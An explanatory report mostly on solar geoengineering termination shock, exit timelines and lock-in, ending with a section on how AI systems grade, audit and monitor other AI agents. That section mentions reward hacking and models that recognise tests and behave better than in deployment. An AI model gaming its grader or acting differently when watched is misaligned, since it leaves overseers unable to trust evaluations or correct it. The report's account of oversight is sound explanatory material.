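Nobody has simulated an attempt to restore the AMOC after it has begun to tip. Such an attempt could do harm by making the North Atlantic region much colder than before, because the cooling would arrive while the current was still too weak to carry its usual heat north. This happened in the late-start simulation of Pflüger and colleagues. Sea ice might then spread and shield the water from the cold air that would otherwise help it sink.

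### The price of starting early

Most of this evidence favours using solar geoengineering to prevent damage rather than to reverse it, and some of the debate has moved the same way. Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, complains that supporters increasingly cite avoiding tipping points as a reason to use it. Horton prefers "peak shaving", in which particles limit the worst of the warming while countries cut emissions and adapt. Futerman and colleagues assume a similar plan, in which carbon removal eventually replaces the particles. If injection ended before carbon removal could replace it, it might only have delayed the tipping.

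Starting solar geoengineering earlier means depending on it for longer. In the simulations of Pflüger and colleagues, starting in 2020 instead of 2080 adds 60 years of continuous injection. People would have to keep the system running through any wars, recessions and changes of government in that time, and a sudden stop would become more dangerous as emissions continued. The earlier start does not make the eventual masked warming much larger, because both scenarios have the same greenhouse gases and, after 2080, the same target.

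They would also have to commit before knowing whether they needed to, because a tipping point may become visible only after cooling has lost much of its power to reverse the change. Sillmann and colleagues object that pre-emptive use would mean taking an unprecedented risk without knowing which emergencies it had prevented or even caused. Even if the ice sheet stayed in place, nobody could be sure whether the particles had saved it, and a government that wanted to stop injecting them would have no safe way to find out.

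## What happens if solar geoengineering stops suddenly

A government could safely end solar geoengineering if it did so slowly enough, or if the particles had never masked much warming. Common Dreams, a US news site, quotes a 2021 European Parliament briefing that makes no exception for either case: "Once started, solar geoengineering cannot be stopped." *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) had already rejected that claim.

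Termination shock is a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after solar geoengineering stops. It happens only if the programme was producing a large amount of cooling, stops suddenly, and stays stopped for many months or longer. There would be no shock if a small programme ended overnight, a large one wound down over decades, or a large one broke down but soon restarted.

### From a month to a decade

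Scientists haven't agreed on what rate of warming is dangerous, so Parker and Irvine took their benchmarks from projections without geoengineering. In these projections, warming peaks at around 0.2 °C per decade with strong emission cuts and around 0.5 °C per decade with very high emissions. Following an earlier proposal, they used the lower rate as the limit on the extra warming a halt should cause.

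To turn that rate into an amount of cooling, they used simulations in which carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight. About a quarter of the eventual warming arrived within a year and three quarters within a century. Since about half arrives in the first decade, the largest amount of cooling that could safely stop at once is

0.2 °C ÷ ½ = 0.4 °C

Researchers could therefore monitor a programme below this threshold for side effects and end it immediately if they found unacceptable ones. Parker and Irvine offer the threshold tentatively. The extra warming would add to any warming from continuing emissions.

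In a larger programme, two delays would soften a sudden stop. The particles have a lifetime of about a year, so 98% of them would remain after a week and 92% after a month, and it would take just over eight months for half to disappear. The oceans would then take time to warm. Suppose that particles are masking 1 °C of eventual warming when the last aircraft lands. Combining the two delays gives roughly these results:

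| Time since the last injection | Particles left | Warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | Less than 0.01 °C |
| 6 months | 61% | 0.05 °C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.1 °C |
| 3 years | 5% | 0.3 °C |
| 10 years | Almost none | 0.5 °C |

If 1 °C of cooling stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise by 0.5 °C in the first decade and another 0.25 °C over the following 90 years, with the rest of the warming coming later. The first decade would cause most of the damage, because its warming would be two and a half times the limit of 0.2 °C per decade that Parker and Irvine adopted. To stay within that limit, the operators would have to phase out the cooling over 50 years. Allowing 0.5 °C per decade would shorten this to 20 years, but experts generally regard that rate as dangerously fast. Phasing out 2 °C of cooling at 0.2 °C per decade would take a century.

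The slow start gives people time to restart injection. According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), one modelling study found that a large programme interrupted for a year would lose about 20% of its cooling, but would recover it quickly once injection resumed. Marine cloud brightening is a form of solar geoengineering that uses sea-salt particles to make low clouds more reflective. Its operators would have weeks rather than months to restart, because those particles last only days.

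### What the models show

Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, ran the same experiment with 11 climate models. They raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year and dimmed the sun just enough to offset the warming. After 50 years they restored full sunlight at once and ran the models for another 20 years. Just before the dimming stopped, the average model was about 0.1 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, compared with 1.3 °C in simulations without dimming.

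In the decade after dimming stopped, warming across the 11 models was on average 4.1 times as fast as in the simulations without dimming, with a range of 2.4 to 7 times for individual models. Average global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast. The Arctic warmed by about 2.4 °C per decade instead of 0.7 °C.

The models' results were much less consistent for regional rainfall. Most showed more rain at middle and high latitudes and less around the Mediterranean and Caribbean and in northern South America. They also differed on whether plant growth worldwide would speed up or slow down. From these results, a government could expect rapid warming almost everywhere but couldn't tell most farmers whether to prepare for drought.

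Restoring sunlight overnight is harsher than losing particles over a year or two. Jones and colleagues checked how much this mattered by comparing the test with a particle simulation in one of the models. After the stop, the temperature moved towards the level it would have reached without geoengineering. It closed about 63% of the gap in 6.4 years with the restored sunlight and 8.3 years with the particles, so the simplification made only a modest difference.

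These times suggest a faster rebound than Parker and Irvine's rule that half the masked warming returns within a decade. If the gap keeps closing at the same pace, 70 to 80% of it disappears in ten years. The results differ largely because Parker and Irvine count all the warming that would eventually arrive, including the part that takes centuries, while Jones and colleagues count only the warming that the world would already have had by then without geoengineering. If masked warming is counted as Jones and colleagues do, 1 °C of it leads to 0.7 to 0.8 °C of warming in the first decade after a halt, and the safe threshold falls from 0.4 °C to between 0.25 and 0.3 °C. Either result fits the looser limit of "a few tenths of a degree" that Parker and Irvine also give.

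McCusker and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, studied a more severe case in a single detailed model. In the simulation, emissions were very high, particles injected from 2035 returned the climate to its late twentieth-century temperature, and injection stopped in 2060. Over the next 20 years, the planet warmed by 1.16 °C per decade, about six times the observed rate since 1975. In the first five years, summers on land warmed by 3.3 °C per decade.

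The tropics had some of the most unusual changes, because temperatures there normally vary little from one decade to the next. Many regions where people already lack secure food supplies warmed far beyond anything in the twentieth-century simulations. Nearly half the land became drier as it warmed. Good harvests in one region have often made up for bad ones elsewhere, but warming this widespread could leave few regions with a surplus.

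This is close to a worst case because models project more than 4 °C of warming by 2100 under the emissions scenario used, well above the peak expected under current policies. McCusker and colleagues therefore used a simpler model to vary the emissions, the year geoengineering stopped and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. With very high emissions, stopping after 20 years caused warming of 0.2 to 0.6 °C per decade over the following two decades, and stopping after 80 years caused 0.6 to 2 °C per decade. With strong emission cuts, the rate stayed below about 0.4 °C per decade no matter when geoengineering stopped.

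The rate of warming depended mainly on how much radiative forcing jumped when the particles disappeared, and less on the climate's sensitivity. The jump was about 1 watt per square metre after 20 years of masking very high emissions, and more than 5 after 80 years. Termination shock is therefore most severe in a world that kept emitting, which is also where solar geoengineering would have been most useful.

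Wild species would have to move to stay in a suitable climate. If the temperature falls by 1 °C for every 100 km towards the pole, and the climate warms by 0.1 °C a year, a species must move 10 km a year to keep up. The distance is longer in the tropics, where temperature changes little from place to place. SRM360 cites a study in which injection continued for 50 years under moderate emissions and then stopped. On average, species would have to move almost three times as fast as under the same emissions without geoengineering. On land they would typically have to move about 10 km a year, while animals have moved an average of only 1.7 km a year in response to recent warming.

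A rapid rebound might also set off changes that cooling could not reverse. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* lists a collapse of the AMOC and the release of carbon from permafrost among the possibilities. Van Westen and colleagues found that the AMOC collapsed at a lower temperature when carbon dioxide rose faster. This gives some reason for concern, but they did not simulate a halt to geoengineering.

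### The case that a shock is unlikely

These simulations don't estimate how likely a halt is, because the researchers switched the cooling off themselves. Parker and Irvine examined what would have to go wrong in the real world. To cause a shock, attackers would have to get past the defences and disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably spread over many airfields. Everyone else in the world would then have to fail to restart injection for many months. A cyberattack might disable the whole system at once, but there would still be months to repair it before a shock.

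They therefore propose that operators guard the bases like nuclear power plants, spread them over several regions and keep spare aircraft. Other countries could also maintain their own fleets. Russia, China and the European Union have built satellite navigation systems even though they can use the American one, so states sometimes pay for this kind of duplication.

Cost would rarely be an obstacle. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for the initial equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run a very large programme. Even if the combined output of the world's 20 largest economies fell by 90%, maintaining the programme would cost them no more than 1% of what remained. The United States or China could lose 70% of its output and still fund the programme alone with less than 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

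A government might also stop the programme on purpose, but if several countries can inject particles, another can take over and continue the cooling. Parker and Irvine also doubt that many opponents would want an abrupt end. People who fought the building of a nuclear power plant near their homes would still want its owners to close it safely. Parker and Irvine think scientists would probably notice any unexpected side effects worse than a termination shock while the programme was still small enough to stop.

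Because of this protection against a sudden halt, a country that suffered droughts caused by the particles could not stop the injections either, unless the most powerful states agreed. Parker and Irvine acknowledge this drawback and expect poor countries to be the most exposed.

Parker and Irvine show that people could build a resilient system at a reasonable price, given current estimates of its cost and of how long the particles last, but not that people would build one. They themselves mention the flood defences of New Orleans and the nuclear plant at Fukushima, where people failed to take sufficient precautions against a foreseeable danger. If injection proved much more expensive or technically harder than expected, fewer countries could provide a backup.

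### Who would keep the spare aircraft

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon thinks Parker and Irvine treat the hardest part of the problem as settled. In her reply, *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* (2019), she argues that their "relatively simple" policies would require states and private companies to trust one another for decades, perhaps centuries. The title refers to Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best.

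She first argues that spreading the system across several countries would still leave it vulnerable to a disaster in one of them. If China made the aircraft, Russia the nozzles and Iran the sulfur compounds, while Canada ran the monitoring, an earthquake in China could stop the whole system. A second set of suppliers would at least double the cost, and each supplier would have to keep its parts compatible with those they might replace. The system would also be harder to defend than a power plant, because its aircraft move and its supply chains cross many borders.

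Parker and Irvine propose something closer to several complete systems than to one system with dispersed parts. McKinnon argues that having several complete systems would create rivalry. Any state with a working backup would have great power over the world's temperature, and other states would want the same power. This could lead to an arms race, and some states might sabotage the existing system to replace it with their own, so the backups could make a halt more likely.

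This danger is plausible, but it does not lead directly to a shock. A state that destroyed a rival's fleet to gain control of the temperature would want to start its own injections quickly, and if it did so within a few months, there would be little rebound. The worst outcome would require rivals to keep destroying each other's aircraft, or the saboteur to overestimate what its own system could do. McKinnon identifies an incentive for such conflict but does not estimate how strong it would be compared with the common interest in avoiding a shock.

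She also objects that a state may not take a precaution just because it can afford to. Governments have been able to afford large emission cuts for decades and have not made them. The comparison is limited, though, because emission cuts work only if most large emitters take part, and each country pays for cuts that mainly benefit others. One capable country could restart injection alone, but only if it already owned the equipment, and a government has little reason to buy spare aircraft if it expects another to do so.

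The deeper disagreement is about how to reason when nobody knows the probabilities. Parker and Irvine say that worst cases alone cannot lead to useful policy conclusions, because risk depends on likelihood as well as harm. McKinnon would start from the worst cases. She draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people should take precautions without an exact probability if the possible loss is massive, they understand well how it would happen, and the conditions for it are building up. She argues that policymakers have no right to assume states will behave well when other people would bear the consequences, though she does not claim that states will behave badly.

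That is a good reason not to count on backups that nobody has built. It is a less decisive reason to reject solar geoengineering, because warming without it also threatens massive losses, in ways scientists understand. A rule that requires precautions against both dangers can't be used to choose between them when avoiding one means risking the other.

### When another disaster stops the injections

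Even countries that trusted each other completely might be unable to restart the system after a large enough disaster. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a long-running programme that masks a great deal of warming and that everyone has good reason to maintain. A pandemic, a nuclear war or some other catastrophe then destroys the ability to continue the injections, and the survivors face rapid warming as well.

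Whether solar geoengineering could resume depends largely on the size of the first disaster. If one country ran the programme and suffered a local collapse, others could take over, and even those that opposed geoengineering could restart it to phase it out slowly. If many countries had the means to inject particles, only a global catastrophe could disable them all. Neither world war would have been large enough, because each left major industrial countries with their technology intact.

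For the global case, Baum and colleagues imagine a pandemic that kills much of the population and ends trade between regions. The survivors live in isolated farming communities and return to manual labour when their fuel and fertiliser run out. Temperatures then rise by several degrees per decade. Farmers no longer know which crops will suit the next season, no climate scientists are left to advise them, and they may have no seeds for the crops that would grow. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, but they think the survivors might also adapt and rebuild.

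If a nuclear war stopped solar geoengineering, soot from burning cities would first block sunlight and cool the planet quickly, while the geoengineering particles were still in the air. As the soot and particles cleared, the temperature would swing from severe cold to rapid warming. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) notes that nobody had modelled this combination.

Tang and Kemp describe termination shock as a latent risk, which stays dormant until something else triggers it. They argue that solar geoengineering would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but some unlikely outcomes much worse. They add another possible trigger, a solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859. A storm of that size today could cut off electricity in many countries for months or even years, and disable satellites, aircraft electronics and the instruments that monitor the particles.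 Spreading bases across continents protects against accidents at individual bases, but a solar storm could damage all of them at once.

They also doubt that governments would use the months available for a restart. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists estimated that three billion more vaccine doses would cost $18 billion to $120 billion and bring benefits worth $17.4 trillion, yet production remained far too low. After a much worse disaster, restarting the injections would have to compete with feeding people and restoring power.

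The available probabilities are high enough to take seriously, though they are too imprecise to settle the matter. Estimates of the chance of a very large solar storm within about a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%. One model cited by Tang and Kemp puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, or about 36% over 50 years if that rate held. But some of these events would leave at least one country able to inject particles, and stopping would cause a shock only if the particles were masking a great deal of warming. Tang and Kemp accept that only the greatest calamities and the largest programmes would produce the outcome they fear.

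This argument limits what backups can achieve, but it does not show that solar geoengineering would make humanity less safe overall. For Baum and colleagues, that depends on whether it would raise or lower the chance that advanced civilisation ends for good. In simplified form, it lowers that chance if

*r* > *q* × *d*

Here *r* is how much the cooling would reduce the risk of such an ending from climate change, *q* is the chance that a catastrophe disables the injections, and *d* is the added chance that the survivors never recover because temperatures rebound. If *q* were 10% and *d* were 5%, geoengineering would pass this test only if *r* were more than half a percentage point.

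Those two values are invented. Baum and colleagues say there is almost no understanding of how an already collapsed society would cope with such rapid warming, so any figure for *d* is close to a guess. The value would certainly depend on how much warming had been masked. A rebound of 0.3 °C would add little to the survivors' difficulties, while one of 3 °C could ruin the harvests they needed to stay alive.

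## How long solar geoengineering would have to continue, and why it is hard to leave

The more warming the particles hide, the more dangerous a sudden halt would be, so supporters of solar geoengineering usually propose it as a temporary measure that countries would phase out as emissions fell and carbon removal caught up. Most estimates of how long this would take are a century or more.

### Plans for temporary use

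Keith and MacMartin (2015) argued in *A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering* that the technology does not inherently require permanent use. They attributed the impression that it does to the scenarios researchers usually study, in which particles stop all further warming or return the world to its pre-industrial temperature. They proposed injecting just enough particles to halve the growth of radiative forcing, and adjusting the amount as evidence came in.

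Suppose that forcing would otherwise grow for 60 years and then level off. If solar geoengineering halved the rate of growth, forcing would take 120 years to reach the same level. The cooling would increase for the first 60 years, then shrink to nothing over the next 60 as the actual forcing caught up. In Keith and MacMartin's example, which assumes moderate emissions, solar geoengineering delays 2 °C of warming by 13 years and 2.5 °C by 32 years.

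Without carbon removal, this plan delays warming but doesn't lower the final temperature. Keith and MacMartin think the delay is valuable anyway, because much of the damage depends on how fast the climate changes.

Holding the temperature below a fixed limit is more demanding because injections would have to continue indefinitely, or until carbon dioxide concentrations had fallen far enough (MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith, 2014, *Solar geoengineering to limit the rate of temperature change*). Peak shaving, which would keep the world below a limit such as 1.5 °C, therefore depends on carbon removal unless people are willing to wait centuries for natural processes to absorb the carbon.

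### From 80 years to several centuries

Hornigold and Allen (2021), in *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies*, give a simple rule for how long peak shaving takes. They assume that emissions start falling at a steady rate when the world reaches the limit, pass zero, and keep falling until removal exceeds emissions by as much as emissions once exceeded removal. The unmasked temperature then rises more and more slowly, peaks when net emissions reach zero, and comes down as a mirror image of the way it went up. This gives

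years of use = 4 × (masked warming at the peak) ÷ (warming per year at the start)

For a peak of 2 °C, a limit of 1.5 °C and warming of 0.25 °C per decade, solar geoengineering would have to continue for 4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.025 = 80 years. The last 40 of those years would come after emissions had reached net zero. If the world cooled only half as fast as it had warmed, those 40 years would become 80, and the total would be 120.

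In Hornigold and Allen's climate modelling, shaving the same peak took at least a century unless the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide. High sensitivity shortens the programme because less carbon accounts for the excess warming, so people have less to remove. If removal never reaches tens of billions of tonnes a year, they expect any substantial peak shaving to last several centuries.

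Baur, Nauels and colleagues explored a much wider range of futures in *The deployment length of solar radiation modification* (2023). They took 355 emission scenarios that matched countries' pledges for 2030 and extended them to 2500, choosing later emission cuts and carbon removal partly at random. They ran each scenario 600 times in a simple climate model, varying how strongly the climate responds. Solar geoengineering could start in 2030 and kept warming at 1.5 °C until warming would have stayed at that level without it.

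Of the resulting 213,000 cases, 5% never needed solar geoengineering and 15% needed it for more than 470 years. Baur and colleagues also looked at cases that would reach about 2.4 °C in 2100 without it, the warming then expected under countries' pledges. In these cases, solar geoengineering lasted at least 100 years, and usually 150 to 300. Even where warming would have peaked at around 1.8 °C, it lasted between 96 and 195 years in half of the cases.

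These shares depend on which assumptions were included, so they are not probabilities. Some assumptions were generous. They allowed net removal to reach 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as the world now emits from fossil fuels, with no limits from cost or land use.

How long the programme lasts depends on emission cuts, carbon removal and the climate's response. For instance, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide may cool the planet less than adding a tonne warmed it, because the ocean is still responding to past warming. A government that started injections would therefore not know whether it was committing its successors to decades or centuries of injections.

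The latest comparison of detailed climate models covers only the beginning of such a programme. In *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026) used four models to simulate injections that held warming at about 1.5 °C from 2035 to the end of 2084. In all four, each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year produced about 0.1 °C of cooling, though Lee and colleagues warn that this agreement may not mean the figure is accurate.

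### Masked warming as a debt

In *The Geoengineering Put*, the economists Hartzmark and Shue (2026) describe masked warming as "ecological debt". Solar geoengineering limits the damage from warming, as a put option limits an owner's losses, but the debt grows as long as emissions exceed removal, and a termination shock amounts to defaulting on it.

Their model connects carbon dioxide and temperature with one formula:

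*T* = 2.3 × log₂(*S* ÷ 280)

Here *S* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), 280 is its pre-industrial value, and *T* is the warming in °C without solar geoengineering. Each doubling of the concentration adds 2.3 °C. Today's 427 ppm gives 1.4 °C. In the main version of the model, a country suffering from extreme heat starts injections, alone or with others, when warming reaches 2 °C at 512 ppm, and the injections then hold warming at that level. At 800 ppm, warming without the injections would be about 3.5 °C, so the debt would be 1.5 °C.

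Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends, and that nobody ever restarts it. In their model, a halt brings back the warming and permanently reduces the economy's productivity, by 1% if it happens at 600 ppm and 12.5% at 800 ppm. The 0.5% is not a measured risk. Parker and Irvine complained in 2018 that researchers had given little thought to how likely a termination shock was.

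Fusion or another source of cheap clean energy could stop the debt from growing, but repaying it in less than centuries takes carbon removal. At first, solar geoengineering makes carbon removal less rewarding to invent. In the model, the inventor of cheap removal earns the carbon price for each tonne removed. That price reflects the harm that another tonne of carbon dioxide would do, which is smaller while particles are masking the warming. At 600 ppm, the price is $121 a tonne without solar geoengineering, but only $33 with a programme that can never fail. The risk of termination pushes the price back up, because each extra tonne makes a halt more damaging. Several comparisons with a world without solar geoengineering therefore reverse as the debt grows:

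| Carbon dioxide | Masked warming | What happens in the model above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 512 ppm | None yet | Injections begin |
| 665 ppm | 0.9 °C | The carbon price is higher than without solar geoengineering |
| 667 ppm | 0.9 °C | Fossil fuel companies are worth less than without it |
| 706 ppm | 1.1 °C | Inventing carbon removal pays better than without it |
| 831 ppm | 1.6 °C | People are worse off than at the same concentration without it |

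The incentive to invent removal thus stays weaker until CO2 reaches about 706 ppm, when the debt is already large. Measured from today, however, the average wait for cheap removal rises only from 49 to 50 years, probably in part because the breakthrough may come before injections begin.

Cheap carbon removal might not be enough to end the programme. Hartzmark and Shue assume it could remove 15 billion tonnes a year. But it also lowers the carbon price, so people burn more fossil fuel. At around 644 ppm, the new emissions cancel out the removal. Starting from 650 ppm, the chance of returning to 512 ppm before a termination is 54% if cheap removal is already available, and 64% if cheap clean energy is available too.

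Even so, people in the model are better off with solar geoengineering in the main case. The gain is worth 0.015% of consumption when valued from today, and 0.19% when valued from the start of injections. People still gain if a halt at 800 ppm destroys 25% of productivity instead of 12.5%, or if neither breakthrough ever comes. They become worse off when termination is very likely and does substantial damage even at moderate concentrations. In one such case, where a programme has a 4% chance of termination each year and so lasts 25 years on average, the gain at the start of injections becomes a loss of 0.07%.

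Ruling out any restart makes termination look worse in the model, but other assumptions favour solar geoengineering. The model leaves out any harm the particles do while the programme is running. It also discounts future welfare by 2% a year, so a loss a century from now counts for about 14% as much as the same loss today. Discounting favours starting because relief from heat comes early and the worst terminations come late. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, rejects this kind of cost-benefit analysis partly because she thinks such discounting gives too little weight to the interests of future people.

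### Working out an exit

The same simplified figures give a rough idea of what it would take to leave. Suppose that particles are holding warming at 1.5 °C when carbon dioxide peaks at 560 ppm, twice the pre-industrial level. Unmasked warming is then 2.3 °C, so the particles are hiding 0.8 °C. By Lee and colleagues' figure, that would take about 8 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. To manage without the particles, the world has to return to the concentration that gives 1.5 °C:

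280 × 2^(1.5 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 440 ppm

Hartzmark and Shue count about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each ppm, so lowering the concentration by 120 ppm means removing about 940 billion tonnes. At a net 10 billion tonnes a year, this takes 94 years. With a 0.5% chance of termination each year, the chance that the programme ends before the debt is gone is

1 − 0.995^94 ≈ 38%

Faster removal helps twice, because it shortens both the work and the exposure to risk:

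| Net removal per year | Years to exit | Chance of termination before the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tonnes | 188 | 61% |
| 10 billion tonnes | 94 | 38% |
| 20 billion tonnes | 47 | 21% |
| 40 billion tonnes | 24 | 11% |

Net removal means removal minus new emissions. If the world could remove 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, it would have to cut its emissions from about 40 billion tonnes a year to 5 billion to achieve a net removal of 10 billion. That capacity is far beyond what specialists expect soon. In a survey that Hartzmark and Shue cite, the middle estimate for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air was 1.7 billion tonnes a year in 2050, assuming strong climate policy.

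A less ambitious target would make the exit much easier. Hartzmark and Shue use an exit point of 2 °C, or 512 ppm. Reaching that level from 560 ppm means removing about 375 billion tonnes of CO2, which takes 37 years at the same net rate and carries a 17% chance of termination.

The 38% also includes late halts that would do fairly little damage. After about 50 years of removal, solar geoengineering would be masking 0.4 °C of warming, the most that Parker and Irvine thought could safely be unmasked at once. The chance of a halt before then is about 22%.

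However, the 94 years count only from the start of net removal. If particles had held warming at 1.5 °C since the concentration passed 440 ppm, and the concentration had risen by 3 ppm a year, the programme would already be 40 years old at the peak. It would last 134 years in total, with a 49% chance of termination during that time. That total is still slightly shorter than in most of Baur and colleagues' cases with similar warming.

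In the formula, temperature follows carbon dioxide immediately, but the real ocean would delay the response. The formula also omits changes in other greenhouse gases. Land and ocean would naturally absorb some carbon dioxide, which would shorten the exit, but they would release some of it again as removal lowered the concentration in the air. The calculation treats every termination as permanent, although a restart within a few months would prevent most of the rebound.

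### Whether masking would weaken emission cuts

In the example, each extra year of emissions at today's rate would add four years of removal. A programme meant to buy time could therefore have to run longer if it made governments less willing to cut emissions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) calls this danger a new form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when something else limits the consequences. It also warns of centuries of path dependence.

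Baur and colleagues cite five studies for the view that solar geoengineering does not reduce the public's willingness to cut emissions, and more works for the view that it could undermine efforts to cut them. One study, by Merk and colleagues, appears on both lists. Public attitudes are also an indirect guide to what governments and companies would do.

Hartzmark and Shue model that economic response. They find that the prospect of solar geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax by about 3% today and makes fossil fuel companies 6.5% more valuable. When injections begin, the tax is 45% lower than it would otherwise be, and the companies are worth 59% more. The lower tax makes sense in the model because masking reduces the harm from each tonne while it lasts. But the model assumes that a single planner sets the tax for the whole world and accounts for future terminations. A government facing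 an election in two years might give those terminations much less weight and allow more emissions than the model does.

Supporters have two main replies. The first, from Keith (2015) in *Patient Geoengineering*, is to make the programme temporary, moderate and responsive from the outset. Keith is addressing the common worry that cooling at about $1 billion a year would be so cheap that civilisation became "addicted" to it and gave up on cutting emissions. The reply describes a good programme, but not what would make later governments stick to the plan.

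Wieners, Hofbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Solar Radiation Modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*, agree that solar geoengineering cannot replace emission cuts, but stress that the world may miss the 1.5 °C limit anyway, so refusing to consider geoengineering also carries risks. Masking warming can weaken only the cuts that governments would otherwise have made. If they were going to make few, there would be little to weaken, but the masked warming would grow quickly with or without moral hazard.

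### Who would want to stop?

Removing the excess carbon dioxide would bring few visible benefits. In the example, warming stays at 1.5 °C throughout the 94 years of removal. People would pay every year to take 10 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. In return, they would get a less acidic ocean and a shrinking risk of sudden warming that might never have happened. A government short of money could cut the removal budget without anyone feeling warmer, as long as the injections continued.

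Some groups would also profit from keeping the programme going. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, owners of fossil fuel companies gain from solar geoengineering until the concentration reaches about 667 ppm. The companies that supplied the particles and aircraft would lose their business when injections ended, and investors have already put $75 million into one firm in the field. Carbon removal companies would have an interest in ending the programme, but their success lowers the carbon price they earn.

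*Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by a former supporter of research, argues that politics could lead to dependence without anyone planning it. In its scenario, researchers develop the technology for emergencies only, but campaigners describe every climate disaster as an emergency, and politicians welcome a response that costs voters little. No global institution has the legitimacy to decide when to start or how to stop. The essay also describes the effects of climate change so far as marginal, which many climate scientists would dispute, but its point about institutions doesn't depend on that view.

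### Commitments that begin with research

Some critics think the dependence could begin long before anyone cools the planet. Cairns (2014), in *Climate geoengineering*, reviews research on how technologies become hard to abandon and applies it to climate interventions. Solar geoengineering might prolong the use of fossil fuels, or might itself become locked in because its infrastructure would be large and stopping would be dangerous. Cairns also reports the concern that researchers and policymakers may already be framing the subject too narrowly. She notes that scholars still dispute the underlying ideas of path dependence and lock-in.

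McKinnon describes four ways in which research could lead to deployment:

- **Scale:** starting a programme is expensive, so money already spent on one approach makes it harder for a better one to get funding. At some point, the only full test is to cool the whole planet, and a rival technique can't have a clean test in a stratosphere already full of particles.
- **Learning:** the technique that people have studied most keeps improving, which weakens the case for funding its untested rivals.
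- **Expectations:** people get used to what exists. Children born during a long trial would have no memory of the sky before it.
- **Rivalry:** when some countries have research programmes, others have reason to speed up their own, as happened with nuclear weapons.

She wants rules that would let overseers watch for signs of lock-in and slow or shut down a programme when they appear. Overseers could, for instance, withdraw its funding or, at a later stage, ban large field tests through a treaty. The rules would also cover computer modelling and laboratory work, but she does not call for a moratorium. Gardiner and McKinnon (2024) add that research itself could come to serve the present generation at the expense of later ones.

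McKinnon argues that research with shutdown rules would be a better precaution than research without them, even if emission cuts are likely to fail and studying solar geoengineering is the best precaution left. Her argument is persuasive as long as the rules don't stop useful work by mistake, but she doesn't say exactly which signs should trigger a shutdown. She also accepts that only evidence can show whether lock-in is under way.

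There is little sign so far that research leads quickly to deployment. Twenty years after Crutzen's essay brought the idea into mainstream science, nobody has used solar geoengineering to cool the climate, and many US states have considered bans. But the field was tiny for most of that time, so its history is a weak guide to what would happen if it became much larger and partly commercial.

Keith and MacMartin draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They would rather start early with a small amount of cooling than wait for an emergency, because any unexpected harm would be smaller and governments would have time to learn how to manage the programme. In the first year of their scenario, two aircraft would be enough. But they concede that if lock-in is strong enough, even a small start is effectively a commitment to large-scale use, and that their scenario ignores the institutions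 that could cause lock-in.

As long as research or a small trial masked little or no warming, the only pressure to continue it would come from budgets, careers and national rivalry, and a government could still stop it despite that pressure.

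## How AI systems are used to oversee other AI systems, and how well it works

Unlike solar geoengineering, AI oversight is already in daily use. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and add that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. If a developer switched off an AI overseer, the loss would depend on what the overseer does and how often it does it correctly.

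### Four jobs, from training to aftermath

Oversight begins during training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but grading a legal summary takes judgement. Developers can use another model for this, since no staff could score millions of attempts. Grading shapes behaviour before anyone uses the model, so doing it well prevents harm. Careless grading can cause harm by rewarding cheating, which teaches the model to cheat more. AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, describes this as a growing problem with AI agents.

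Before releasing a model, developers audit it using another AI system. This auditor puts the model in situations that might reveal bad behaviour, such as an urgent request to repair a broken safety tool, and scores the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did. An audit detects problems but prevents harm only if the developer retrains the model or holds it back.

Once the model is working as an agent, a monitor reads its actions and often its written reasoning. UK AISI explains that a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. A monitor that reads a command before the software runs it can block the command and prevent the harm, but one that reads the log ten minutes later can only help stop the damage from spreading.

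After an incident, investigators reconstruct what happened. They are too late to prevent the harm, but they can tell people which passwords to change, which files to restore and what to fix before the next time. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, argues that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing, monitoring and investigation.

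None of these jobs reverses harm by itself, so AI oversight, like solar geoengineering, is better at preventing damage than repairing it. Someone may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't make a leaked secret private again.

### What developers do, and why

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for ways to make a model misbehave. Fixed tests are easy to repeat, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, so developers also need evidence from real use.

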